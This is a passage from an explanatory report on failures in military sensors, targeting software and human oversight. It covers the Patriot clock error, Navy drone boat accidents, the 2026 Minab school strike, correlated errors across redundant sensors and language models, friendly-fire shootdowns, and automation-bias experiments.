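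The computer counted time in tenths of a second and stored the count as a whole number. To predict where a missile would be, it had to convert the count into seconds, which meant multiplying by 0.1. A binary computer cannot store 0.1 exactly, just as nobody can write one third exactly as a decimal, because the digits never end. The Patriot's computer had room for 24 binary digits and dropped the rest. This made each tick about 0.000000095 seconds too short. A hundred hours contain 3.6 million ticks, so the error grew to:

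3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 seconds = 0.343 seconds

A third of a second matters because the missile travels well over a kilometre every second. After the radar first detected a possible Scud, the computer calculated the area where it should appear next, called the range gate, and ignored everything outside it. If the radar detected an object inside the gate, the computer classified it as a Scud; otherwise, it treated the first detection as something else. The gate worked like the consistency check on the aircraft, except that here the radar's reading was right and the prediction was wrong.

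GAO calculated how far the gate moved from the centre of the target:

| Hours since the last restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

According to the Army office responsible for the Patriot, the system could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 per cent, which took about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, so the shift was about five times the limit. The distances in the table imply a missile speed of 2,000 metres a second. At the speed GAO gives elsewhere, 3,750 miles an hour, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres, still far beyond the limit.

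The Patriot's designers had not expected it to run for so long. They built it to defend Europe against aircraft and cruise missiles, and to move every few hours to avoid detection. In Saudi Arabia, the Army left batteries in place to guard ports and airfields against missiles more than twice as fast as the targets the system was designed for. A one-hour test would have shown a shift of seven metres, which a tester could easily have dismissed.

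The Army learned of the problem on 11 February, two weeks before the attack, when it received data from recorders that Israeli commanders had attached to their Patriots. The data showed that the gate shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. American commanders had refused to use such recorders because they feared the devices might shut the system down. The Army corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. It did not use the Israeli data to work out how long a battery could safely run, although the calculation was simple. At that rate, the gate would shift by 50 per cent in 20 hours.

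On 21 February the Army warned Patriot crews that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but it didn't say how long was too long. Officials assumed that no crew would run a battery long enough to make it fail. Turning the system off and on again took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero, so a crew that knew the 20-hour limit could have avoided the problem without new software. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. With a correct gate the battery could have fired at the Scud, though it might still have missed.

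### Drone boats that stalled and accelerated

In the Patriot, a single computer used a correct reading but made a wrong calculation. Newer uncrewed vehicles often combine software from several companies, which adds another possible source of errors. Reuters reported in August 2025 on two accidents during US Navy tests of drone boats.

In July 2025, a drone boat stalled off California during a test of boats built by two rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, a second drone boat ran into its starboard side, flew over the deck and landed back in the water. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes footage of the second boat approaching at high speed and hitting a wave before riding up over the first.

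A few weeks earlier, a support boat was towing a BlackSea drone boat when the drone suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. Rescuers pulled him out, and he declined medical attention.

An unnamed person with direct knowledge of the matter told Reuters that both accidents resulted from software failures combined with human error. The source mentioned breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomous software. Such breakdowns can occur even if each program works as its developers intended. For example, the steering software might register a boat as switched off while the engine controller still has a last command to carry out. But the source gave no such detail, and Reuters had no other source for the cause.

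The collision involved at least two failures. One boat stalled, and people were already working on that fault, which has been only partly explained in public. Nobody has explained why the other boat kept going. Its sensors may not have detected a stationary grey hull in the waves, or its software may have detected the hull and failed to steer away, and each of these problems would need a different fix.

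The Navy and both boat builders declined to comment. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which had bought technology for the tests, indefinitely paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, whose software controlled some of the boats. L3Harris told Reuters it stood behind the safety of its product. The Pentagon did not answer questions about the pause or the causes of the accidents, so the public record doesn't establish that L3Harris's software was at fault.

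### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US campaign against Iran, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Just Security, a law and policy site, reported that the weapon was a Tomahawk cruise missile. Experts found that fragments were consistent with a Tomahawk, and the United States is the only country in the war known to have them. A preliminary US military inquiry found American forces responsible.

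The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and was still less than 100 yards from the base. According to a Washington Post analysis of satellite pictures, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), a wall had separated the school from the base since 2015, and builders had added separate entrances by early 2016. Amnesty International dates the wall to between 2013 and 2016. The school also had a website.

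Reports of the death toll differ. In March, Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 civilian deaths. Air Force Times reported at least 168 deaths, more than 100 of them children under 12, and Klare put the total at more than 170. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* cites Iranian state media for 182 deaths, 168 of them children. Later reports give lower figures. O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) gives 156 civilian deaths, including 120 children, and Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) gives 123 children. The number 168 appears both as the total and as the number of children, which suggests that somebody confused the two.

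#### How the record stayed wrong

In 2019, at least one American analyst recorded changes to the site in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Military staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry. The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it.

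The age of the satellite pictures only partly explains the school strike. The imagery was reportedly seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. By then the wall and the separate entrances had been there for at least three years, so the pictures may well have shown them. But the database identified the site as military. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt this unless they compared current pictures with older ones to see what had changed.

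Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare target records with public services such as Google Maps and send any conflicts to a person. This could have worked in Minab, where the school's play area was visible on Google Earth. It would work less well for a clinic in a converted warehouse that no public map shows.

Sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed alerts that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date, and approved strikes anyway, including the one on the Minab school. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", to supply enough targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that the alerts were built into the platform staff used to prepare targets and prompted them to verify old information again.

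An alert that a record is old gives commanders less information than an alert that a building is a school. If many Iranian records carried the same alert, commanders could not have used it to tell which ones were wrong. They would have had to check those targets again, which would have delayed some strikes, or leave them off the first day's list. The military also has an optional procedure, target vetting, for checking the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone requested it for the school. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once ran Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

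#### What officials and companies say about AI

Officials' accounts of AI's role have changed. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that the error was probably a common human mistake in wartime and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. The newspaper also reported that Claude, the language model in the Maven Smart System, helped identify points of interest for intelligence officers but did not directly create targets. In May, Klare wrote that AI's role was unclear, but cited a preliminary assessment by US Central Command that the school had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision.

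By September, officials familiar with the full investigation were describing a larger role for AI in the strike. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises their account to Bloomberg. They described outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, too little time and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. The IBTimes UK headline, *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026), goes further than the findings in the article, which also include cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm. In March, Air Force Times reported that the Pentagon had cut Central Command's civilian casualty team from ten people to one.

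The two accounts are compatible. The school's false classification as a naval base was already in the database, and software that uses a database will normally repeat what is in it. None of the reports describes a model making that mistake from an image. AI could still have made a wrong strike more likely by helping the military prepare more than 1,000 targets for a single day, which left staff less time for each. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such casualties often result from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up this type of error if it simply copies existing military tasks.

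Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June 2026 that a human makes the final decision. He also said that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web. His answer is plausible because the military controls the records of how its staff used the model, but it does not establish whether Claude was involved.

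#### What the Pentagon has not released

The evidence that could settle these questions remains secret. An officer from outside Central Command investigated the strike and reportedly submitted a first draft of the report in April. Central Command then kept the draft. An official told Cohen that the failures went back years and needed further examination. As of early July, the Pentagon had also not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. The official said the investigation was meant to replace that review, but another of Cohen's sources said both could have happened at the same time.

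In July, members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release its findings on the Iran school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). President Trump said he didn't think there could be a conclusive report. O'Connor wrote on 26 November 2026 that the Pentagon had still not released its findings. Without them, nobody outside the government can check whether Maven or Claude helped put the school on the list, or whether the officer who approved the strike saw the alert about the age of the record.

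## How faults in several parts combine

The outdated database entry probably wasn't enough by itself to cause the strike at Minab, because repeated reviews and an alert about old intelligence each gave staff a chance to catch it. How often a whole system fails depends on how its parts fit together and whether they tend to fail at the same time.

### Steps that must all succeed

Suppose that hitting the right truck takes five steps. A detector has to find the truck, mapping software has to place it correctly, fusion software has to link it to the right phone call, a database has to describe it correctly, and the weapon has to hit the coordinates. If each step goes right 85 per cent of the time and the failures are independent, the chance that all five go right is:

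0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.44

The force would hit the right truck 44 per cent of the time. If each step were 99 per cent reliable, the figure would be 95 per cent. For the whole chain to work 85 per cent of the time, each step would have to work almost 97 per cent of the time.

Improving the weakest step usually helps most. If four steps are each 99 per cent reliable and the database is right only 60 per cent of the time, the chain succeeds 58 per cent of the time. Making the other four steps perfect, including the detector, would raise this only to 60 per cent, while a database that was right 80 per cent of the time would raise it to 77 per cent.

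The 44 per cent figure also assumes that the steps fail independently. If a dust storm caused all five steps to fail on the same 15 days in 100, the chain would work on the other 85. If no two steps ever failed on the same day, it would work on only 25. The calculation leaves out corrections, such as an analyst deleting a box that the detector drew around a shed roof.

### Two sensors on the same scene

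A second sensor can make up for the first one's errors. The radar in the earlier example flags 85 per cent of hostile contacts and 15 per cent of harmless ones. If the force adds a camera with the same rates, it needs a rule for when the two sensors disagree.

If both sensors must flag a contact before the alarm sounds, the detection rate is 0.85 × 0.85, or 72 per cent, and the false-alarm rate is 0.15 × 0.15, or about 2 per cent. If either sensor can trigger the alarm, the system misses a hostile contact only when both miss it. The detection rate rises to 98 per cent, but the false-alarm rate rises to 28 per cent. The table applies these rules to 10,000 contacts, 100 of them hostile, and adds a vote among three sensors.

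| Rule | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Misses | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 85% | 15% | 15 | 1,485 | 5% |
| Both must flag | 72% | 2% | 28 | 223 | 24% |
| Either may flag | 98% | 28% | 2 | 2,747 | 3% |
| Two of three must flag | 94% | 6% | 6 | 601 | 14% |

Requiring both sensors to report a contact catches more hostile contacts than raising the radar's threshold to reach the same false-alarm rate. A force that raised the threshold on the radar alone until its false-alarm rate fell to 2 per cent would detect only about 53 per cent of the hostile contacts. The vote among three sensors reduces both false alarms and missed contacts. All these gains depend on the sensors erring independently.

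### When one cause affects both

A common-cause failure happens when one cause disables or misleads several supposedly independent parts at once. Safety engineers often estimate the effect with the beta-factor model, which divides each part's failures into those that affect it alone and those that affect every part. Beta is the proportion of a part's failures that affect every part.

Chance that both sensors miss = beta × miss rate + ((1 − beta) × miss rate)²

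With a miss rate of 15 per cent and a beta of one half, the first term is 0.075 and the second is 0.075 squared, or about 0.006. Both sensors therefore miss the same hostile contact about 8 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent if their misses were independent. Adding more sensors of the same kind can't bring the figure below 7.5 per cent, because the common cause affects them too.

The same calculation applies to false alarms. In the next table, both sensors must flag a contact, and beta is the same for misses and false alarms.

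| Beta | Both miss a hostile contact | Both flag a harmless contact | Precision when both flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 24% |
| 0.1 | 3% | 3% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 8% | 9% |
| 1 | 15% | 15% | 5% |

In the bottom row, the second sensor adds no information. An officer who sees two alarms and assumes the sensors' errors are independent would think the contact had a 24 per cent chance of being hostile, when the true figure might be 9 or 5 per cent.

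Common causes matter even more for reliable equipment. Two radios that each fail once in 1,000 missions would fail together once in a million missions if their failures were independent. If a tenth of the failures have a common cause, the radios fail together about once in 10,000 missions, a hundred times as often. The model is crude because many causes affect only some parts. Engineers also need failure records to estimate the share of failures with a common cause, and a force with a new system may have few records.

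### Why independence is rare

Weather is the most obvious shared cause of failure. Fog can hide a truck from the cameras on neighboring towers at the same time. Two rival companies may have trained their recognition models on the same public collection of vehicle pictures, so both models may fail to recognize a launcher that is missing from it. A fault in one supplier's software can affect every ship or battery that runs it.

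Some targets are also harder to find than others. Suppose half the trucks in a district are in the open and half are under trees. Two detectors each miss 2 per cent of the trucks in the open and 28 per cent of those under trees, or 15 per cent overall. Even if their misses are independent within each group, both detectors miss 3.9 per cent of all trucks, compared with 2.25 per cent if every truck were equally hard to find, because most of their misses are among the trucks under trees.

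Duplicate reports are harder to notice. Suppose one building in ten in a town is a weapons store, so the odds for any given building are 1 to 9. An informant names a building, and such reports are six times as likely for a real store as for another building. The odds become 6 to 9, a probability of 40 per cent. If the same report also arrives through an ally's database without the informant's name, fusion software that treats it as new evidence multiplies the odds by six again, to 36 to 9. The probability rises to 80 per cent, although the second copy adds no information. A platform with 179 data sources may have far fewer independent ones.

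### Programs written separately

Software engineers once hoped that versions of the same program written by separate teams would fail independently. A computer would run all the versions and accept the majority's answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption by running 27 versions, written independently from one specification, on a million test cases. Each version used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor.

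The individual versions of the program were extremely reliable. But Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) report in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* that two or more versions failed on the same case substantially more often than would be expected if their failures were independent. Programmers who had no contact with one another could still make mistakes on the same difficult part of the problem.

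Some supporters of the method disputed the experiment. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing it. The result concerns one fairly small program. It means engineers can't calculate the benefit of a vote among versions by multiplying the versions' failure rates, but it doesn't make the vote worthless.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify the assumption that programs fail independently when the software must almost never fail. If two programs each fail once in 10,000 runs and their failures are independent, they will fail together once in 100 million runs on average. To be 95 per cent confident that joint failures are no more common than that, testers would need about 300 million runs without one.

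### AI models that share mistakes

A force that uses a language model to summarise reports might ask a second model to check the first, or put a question to several models and take the majority answer. A second model helps little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions, tested majority voting. When models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

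A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the vote often didn't select it. If 15 models were each right 75 per cent of the time and erred independently, the majority would be right about 98 per cent of the time. The shortfall may come partly from weaker models outvoting better ones, as well as from models making the same mistakes.

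Models bought from different companies may still make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, in one set of tests, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had publicly stated a direct link between the models. That pair was an extreme case, but more accurate models generally tended to give the same wrong answer more often when both were wrong. Better models still make fewer mistakes, but checking one against another may catch a smaller share of those that remain.

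*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means the errors rise and fall exactly together. For human forecasters, the correlation is usually 0.1 to 0.3. The comparison is rough because the human range comes from other research, and because an event that surprises everyone makes all forecasts wrong in the same direction.

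Testers can count shared errors to find out how much a second model adds. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) counts the cases in which two models give the same wrong answer and divides by the number in which at least one is wrong. Suppose two models each get 20 of 100 questions wrong. Both are wrong on 12 of the same questions, and on nine of those they give the same wrong answer. At least one model is wrong on 28 questions, so the score is 9 ÷ 28, or 32 per cent. Comparing the two models' answers would not reveal those nine errors.

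These experiments used written questions, so their figures don't apply directly to drone video. An army could make the same count for two vehicle detectors if it tested both on the same pictures and recorded each detector's answer for each one.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aviators. The computers had classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. No single fault explains the loss of the Tornado, unlike the 1991 failure at Dhahran, which was caused by one clock error.

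The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer picked it up. The computer's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to cover the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado's flight path met them. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

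An identification friend or foe (IFF) system should have prevented the mistake. It sends a radio signal to an aircraft, whose equipment replies automatically with a code. The battery sent the Tornado a signal in Mode 4, an encrypted version of IFF, and got no reply. Ground crew had found the aircraft's IFF working before the engines started, but it developed a fault during the flight, most likely a loss of power. Some power failures gave no warning in the cockpit, so the crew didn't know to follow the procedures for an aircraft without IFF.

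All coalition aircraft also used a simpler unencrypted code, Mode 1, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with another battery. The inquiry thought the lack of this equipment might have made it harder to get the codes. Without it, the crew also lacked a wider picture of the aircraft around them, which would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado. The delay may therefore have weakened two seemingly separate safeguards, the Mode 1 check and the crew's own ability to identify aircraft.

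The crew may also have counted the missing IFF reply twice. The computer treated the lack of a reply as one of the signs of a hostile missile, so the missile symbol partly depended on it. A crew who saw the symbol and then got no reply could easily have taken these as two separate pieces of evidence.

The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But they believed a missile was coming straight at them, and their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence. The inquiry named eight contributory factors in all, including an approach route planned without taking account of where the Patriots were.

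Some of these weaknesses were already known. A series of operational tests had shown the Patriot misclassifying aircraft and missiles, according to Hawley (2007) in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a US Army Research Laboratory report on how people and the system worked together. Software upgrades didn't fully correct the problem, and crew training didn't cover it. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Mode 4 performed very poorly in the war and had done so in many training exercises. The weakness therefore extended across the force, beyond one Tornado.

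Friendly aircraft were also far more common than enemy missiles. The board counted 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of ballistic missiles, which it described as a 4,000-to-1 ratio of friendly to enemy. The ratio compares total flights with missile engagements, not the numbers in the sky at one time, and many flights may never have come near a Patriot. US Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, which is about 0.005 per cent of flights but 18 per cent of the units' 11 engagements.

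The Patriots did well at their main task. The board judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably so, and no attacking ballistic missile caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The board proposed remedies for several parts of the problem: repairing Mode 4, sharing more information between air-defence systems, giving aircraft safe corridors home, and giving operators more control. The senior RAF commander who reviewed the British inquiry also wanted crews to test their IFF after take-off and to get a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure.

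### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Two decades later, a US Navy cruiser made a similar mistake. On 22 December 2024, local time, USS Gettysburg fired two missiles in the Red Sea at F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The ship had misidentified the jets as anti-ship cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, a Yemeni armed group. The first missile hit one jet after both crew members had ejected. The second passed one or two plane-lengths behind another. According to Air Force Times (2025), the ship also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire.

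The Navy's investigation describes trouble with most of the systems that should have distinguished the jets from missiles. Link 16, the radio network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had worked poorly for weeks and was down for about three hours that evening. The ship's IFF equipment failed intermittently and sometimes displayed old data. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the crew had reduced the ship's radar coverage while a helicopter landed and restored it only shortly before the missiles were fired. The article also reports that a radar plane overhead had problems with its radar.

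People on watch didn't know that the IFF system was faulty, so they had reason to treat a missing reply as strong evidence of an enemy. Some also believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed, and the ship's system listed the two jets as "unknown" instead of "friendly".

Whatever made the crew mistake the first jet for a missile was still present when the second appeared about a minute later, so the two cases weren't independent. A Navy officer told reporters that the fault in how IFF worked with other equipment was "across the board", so a second ship with the same software as Gettysburg might not have been an independent check. Since the incident, the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis, the combat system these ships use.

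Human and organisational failures also mattered. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the carrier group, and it took no part in planning that day's attack on the Houthis. After the first report of firing, the officer on watch for the carrier group gave no order to stop for almost five minutes. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little training together, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group. This short summary doesn't mention the equipment faults.

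The investigation held the ship's captain responsible, calling the decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent". It also concluded that action at several levels could have prevented the shooting. Both findings can be true, because a captain can misjudge the evidence on the screens after other people have let it deteriorate. The public version leaves out many of the conclusions, so outsiders can't see how much weight the Navy gave to each fault.

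In both incidents, aircraft were flying home towards the place the defenders were protecting, as an incoming missile would. The defenders expected missiles, got no usable IFF reply and lacked a reliable shared picture of the sky. The main difference is that the IFF fault was in the Tornado in 2003 and in the ship's equipment in 2024.

### Friendly-fire losses in the 2026 Iran war

Official accounts of friendly-fire losses in the war with Iran are much less detailed. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) confirms that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters during Iranian air, missile and drone attacks. All six crew members survived. The statement, dated 2 March, says the cause is under investigation. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury*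 (2026), updated in October, lists the three aircraft as friendly-fire losses without giving a cause.

The Wall Street Journal, citing three people familiar with initial reports, reported that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot down all three aircraft. TWZ considered this plausible given the damage to one aircraft but couldn't confirm it. If the report is right, one mistaken belief about who was in the air may have caused all three losses, and counting them as three separate identification errors would be misleading.

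On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz, and the pilot ejected safely. Central Command's preliminary assessment attributes the ejection to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). A US official confirmed that American forces had fired on the jet (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). The full investigation was still open on 6 December. Neither article reports whether IFF, a data link or any AI system played a part, so it is not yet clear whether the faults of 2003 and 2024 have returned.

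### Sensors built on different physics

One sensor's errors are much easier to catch with another sensor that works on a different physical principle. In nuclear attack warning, satellites detect the infrared glow of a rocket's exhaust, while ground radars detect echoes from the missile itself. The United States looks for evidence from both, a practice called dual phenomenology. Sunlight on clouds misled the Soviet satellites in 1983, but it doesn't produce a missile's echo on radar.

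Requiring two kinds of sensor to agree can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose the satellites and the radars each raise one false alarm a year, at random times, and officers treat an attack as confirmed only if the two alarms come within ten minutes of each other. The alarms would coincide by chance about once in 26,000 years. If shared causes made coincidences 100 times as frequent, they would still happen only about once in 260 years.

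On a battlefield, the value of a second sensor depends on what could mislead both:

| Pair of sensors | Problems that one can catch | Problems that can mislead both |
|---|---|---|
| Two daylight cameras on one mast | Dirt on one lens | Darkness, fog, camouflage |
| Daylight camera and thermal camera | Darkness, an unheated inflatable tank | Thick fog, dense leaves |
| Thermal camera and radar | Fog, a flock of birds | A decoy with a heater and metal reflectors |

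Requiring both kinds of evidence can also delay confirmation of a real attack. A ground radar can't detect a distant missile until the missile rises above the horizon, several minutes into a flight that may last only half an hour. An enemy could prevent confirmation entirely by destroying the radars first. A commander can reduce this risk by sending crews to their posts after one alarm but taking no irreversible steps until the second sensor confirms the attack.

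Separate pieces of evidence also have to reach the people who use them through separate channels. In 1979, checking directly with the satellite and radar stations exposed the exercise data, which more screens fed by the same computers would not have done.

Even entirely separate sensors may all miss the decisive fact. A radar and a thermal camera could both have confirmed that there was a building at the coordinates in Minab without showing that it was a school.

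## How operators respond to an imperfect system

When every sensor misses the decisive fact, the person who approves the action is the last who can catch the mistake. Armed forces often describe this approval as the main safeguard against AI errors. How well it works depends on how often reviewers notice that the software is wrong. Researchers have measured this in several experiments.

### Trusting too much and too little

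Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it or despite contrary evidence. Examples include an officer who approves a strike on a shed because the software labelled it a truck, and a guard who ignores a figure at the fence because no alarm has sounded. An approval step can prevent only the officer's kind of mistake, because in the guard's case the system produces nothing to approve.

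The cry-wolf effect is the opposite response. After many false alarms, people react slowly to new alarms or stop reacting. In 2020, guards at the South Korean border had an alarm every four and a half minutes, and they would almost always have been right to assume it was false. Until an intruder comes, such experience reinforces the habit of ignoring alarms.

Operators may also reject correct output when they are under stress. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, substituted their own wrong judgement. By contrast, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 trusted their system when it wrongly displayed the aircraft as a missile.

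Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether false alarms do more damage than misses. They had 32 students keep a drifting target centred with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The students had to press a button when the gauge left its safe range. Some worked without help, some had a perfect voice alert, and the rest had one of two alerts that were each right in 60 per cent of 80 trials:

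| | Alert prone to false alarms | Alert prone to misses |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 40 | 8 |
| Misses | 0 | 32 |
| False alarms | 32 | 0 |
| Correct silences | 8 | 40 |
| **Accuracy** | **60%** | **60%** |

Students whose alert was prone to false alarms were worse at telling faults from normal readings than students with no alert or one prone to misses. Those other two groups did about equally well. False alarms also hurt performance on the joystick task, even in trials when the alert stayed silent. There was never a fault when it was silent, but the students apparently kept checking the gauge anyway.

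The students responded to 93 per cent of the real alarms and dismissed about two-thirds of the false ones. But the researchers had told them which kind of error to expect and given them at least 18 seconds to respond to each fault. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) found that, in simulated drone flights with alerts of the same reliability, false alarms made people slower to turn to an alert, while misses drew their eyes away from the ground.

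More false alarms don't always make an aid less useful. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) gave student pilots a collision warning that was 75 per cent reliable. When the warning produced four false alarms for every miss, rather than equal numbers of each, the pilots complied with it less, but their accuracy and their performance on a simulated flying task improved. One reason may be that 72 per cent of these alarms were real, compared with 56 per cent in the experiment with the gauge. Only 5 per cent of the radar's alarms were real in the earlier example, so laboratory studies may understate the cry-wolf effect on a quiet border.

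### The 70 per cent crossover point

An aid that is wrong often enough can leave people worse off than if they had no aid. In 2007, Wickens and Dixon compared the results of earlier experiments and estimated that this happens below about 70 per cent reliability, by which they meant accuracy. Such an aid would be harmless if people ignored it, but Wickens and Colcombe note that people may keep depending on a poor aid even when they would do better without it.

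The figure is only approximate. In *Separation Management*, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration with a more rigorous method and 12 studies. They estimated 65 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 39 to 72.

The 2007 comparison also included only experiments in which people could see all the raw data and knew that the aid made mistakes. Those conditions apply to an analyst with the full drone video, but not to a commander who sees a map symbol based on someone else's database entry.

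Rare threats also make reliability hard to measure, because the result depends on how many non-threats the system is credited with correctly ignoring. Rein and colleagues encountered this problem with the software they were assessing, which warns air traffic controllers, up to 20 minutes ahead, that two aircraft may come too close. Its reliability was above the 39-to-72 range when they counted a large set of aircraft pairs about which it had correctly stayed silent, and below the range when they counted none of these correct silences. They looked for a similar crossover point in precision, which doesn't depend on correct silences, but the studies varied too much to give one.

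An accuracy of 85 per cent is above both estimates of the crossover point and above the whole confidence interval. An aid that accurate will probably help on average if threats are about as common as in the laboratory and users can check the raw data. On a border where the system is almost always correct in raising no alarm, the crossover point is of little use in judging whether guards would be better off without it.

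### How often people follow wrong advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023; journal version 2024) ran an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's by features such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds, they judged ten pictures, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

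Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. The advice was random and there were two possible answers, so it would have contradicted participants about half the time, and they probably switched in nearly half of those cases. When the advice came from an AI, the switching rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate background in it and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

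These percentages include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure how much the advice influenced people, not how often it misled them. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than guessing, so they had little to lose by taking the advice.

Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. The analysis covered the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds and the comparison group in 9.0 per cent. These figures understate the risk because they include many rounds in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed its advice an estimated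 8.3 per cent of the time and the comparison group 18.2 per cent, after adjustment for differences between the groups.

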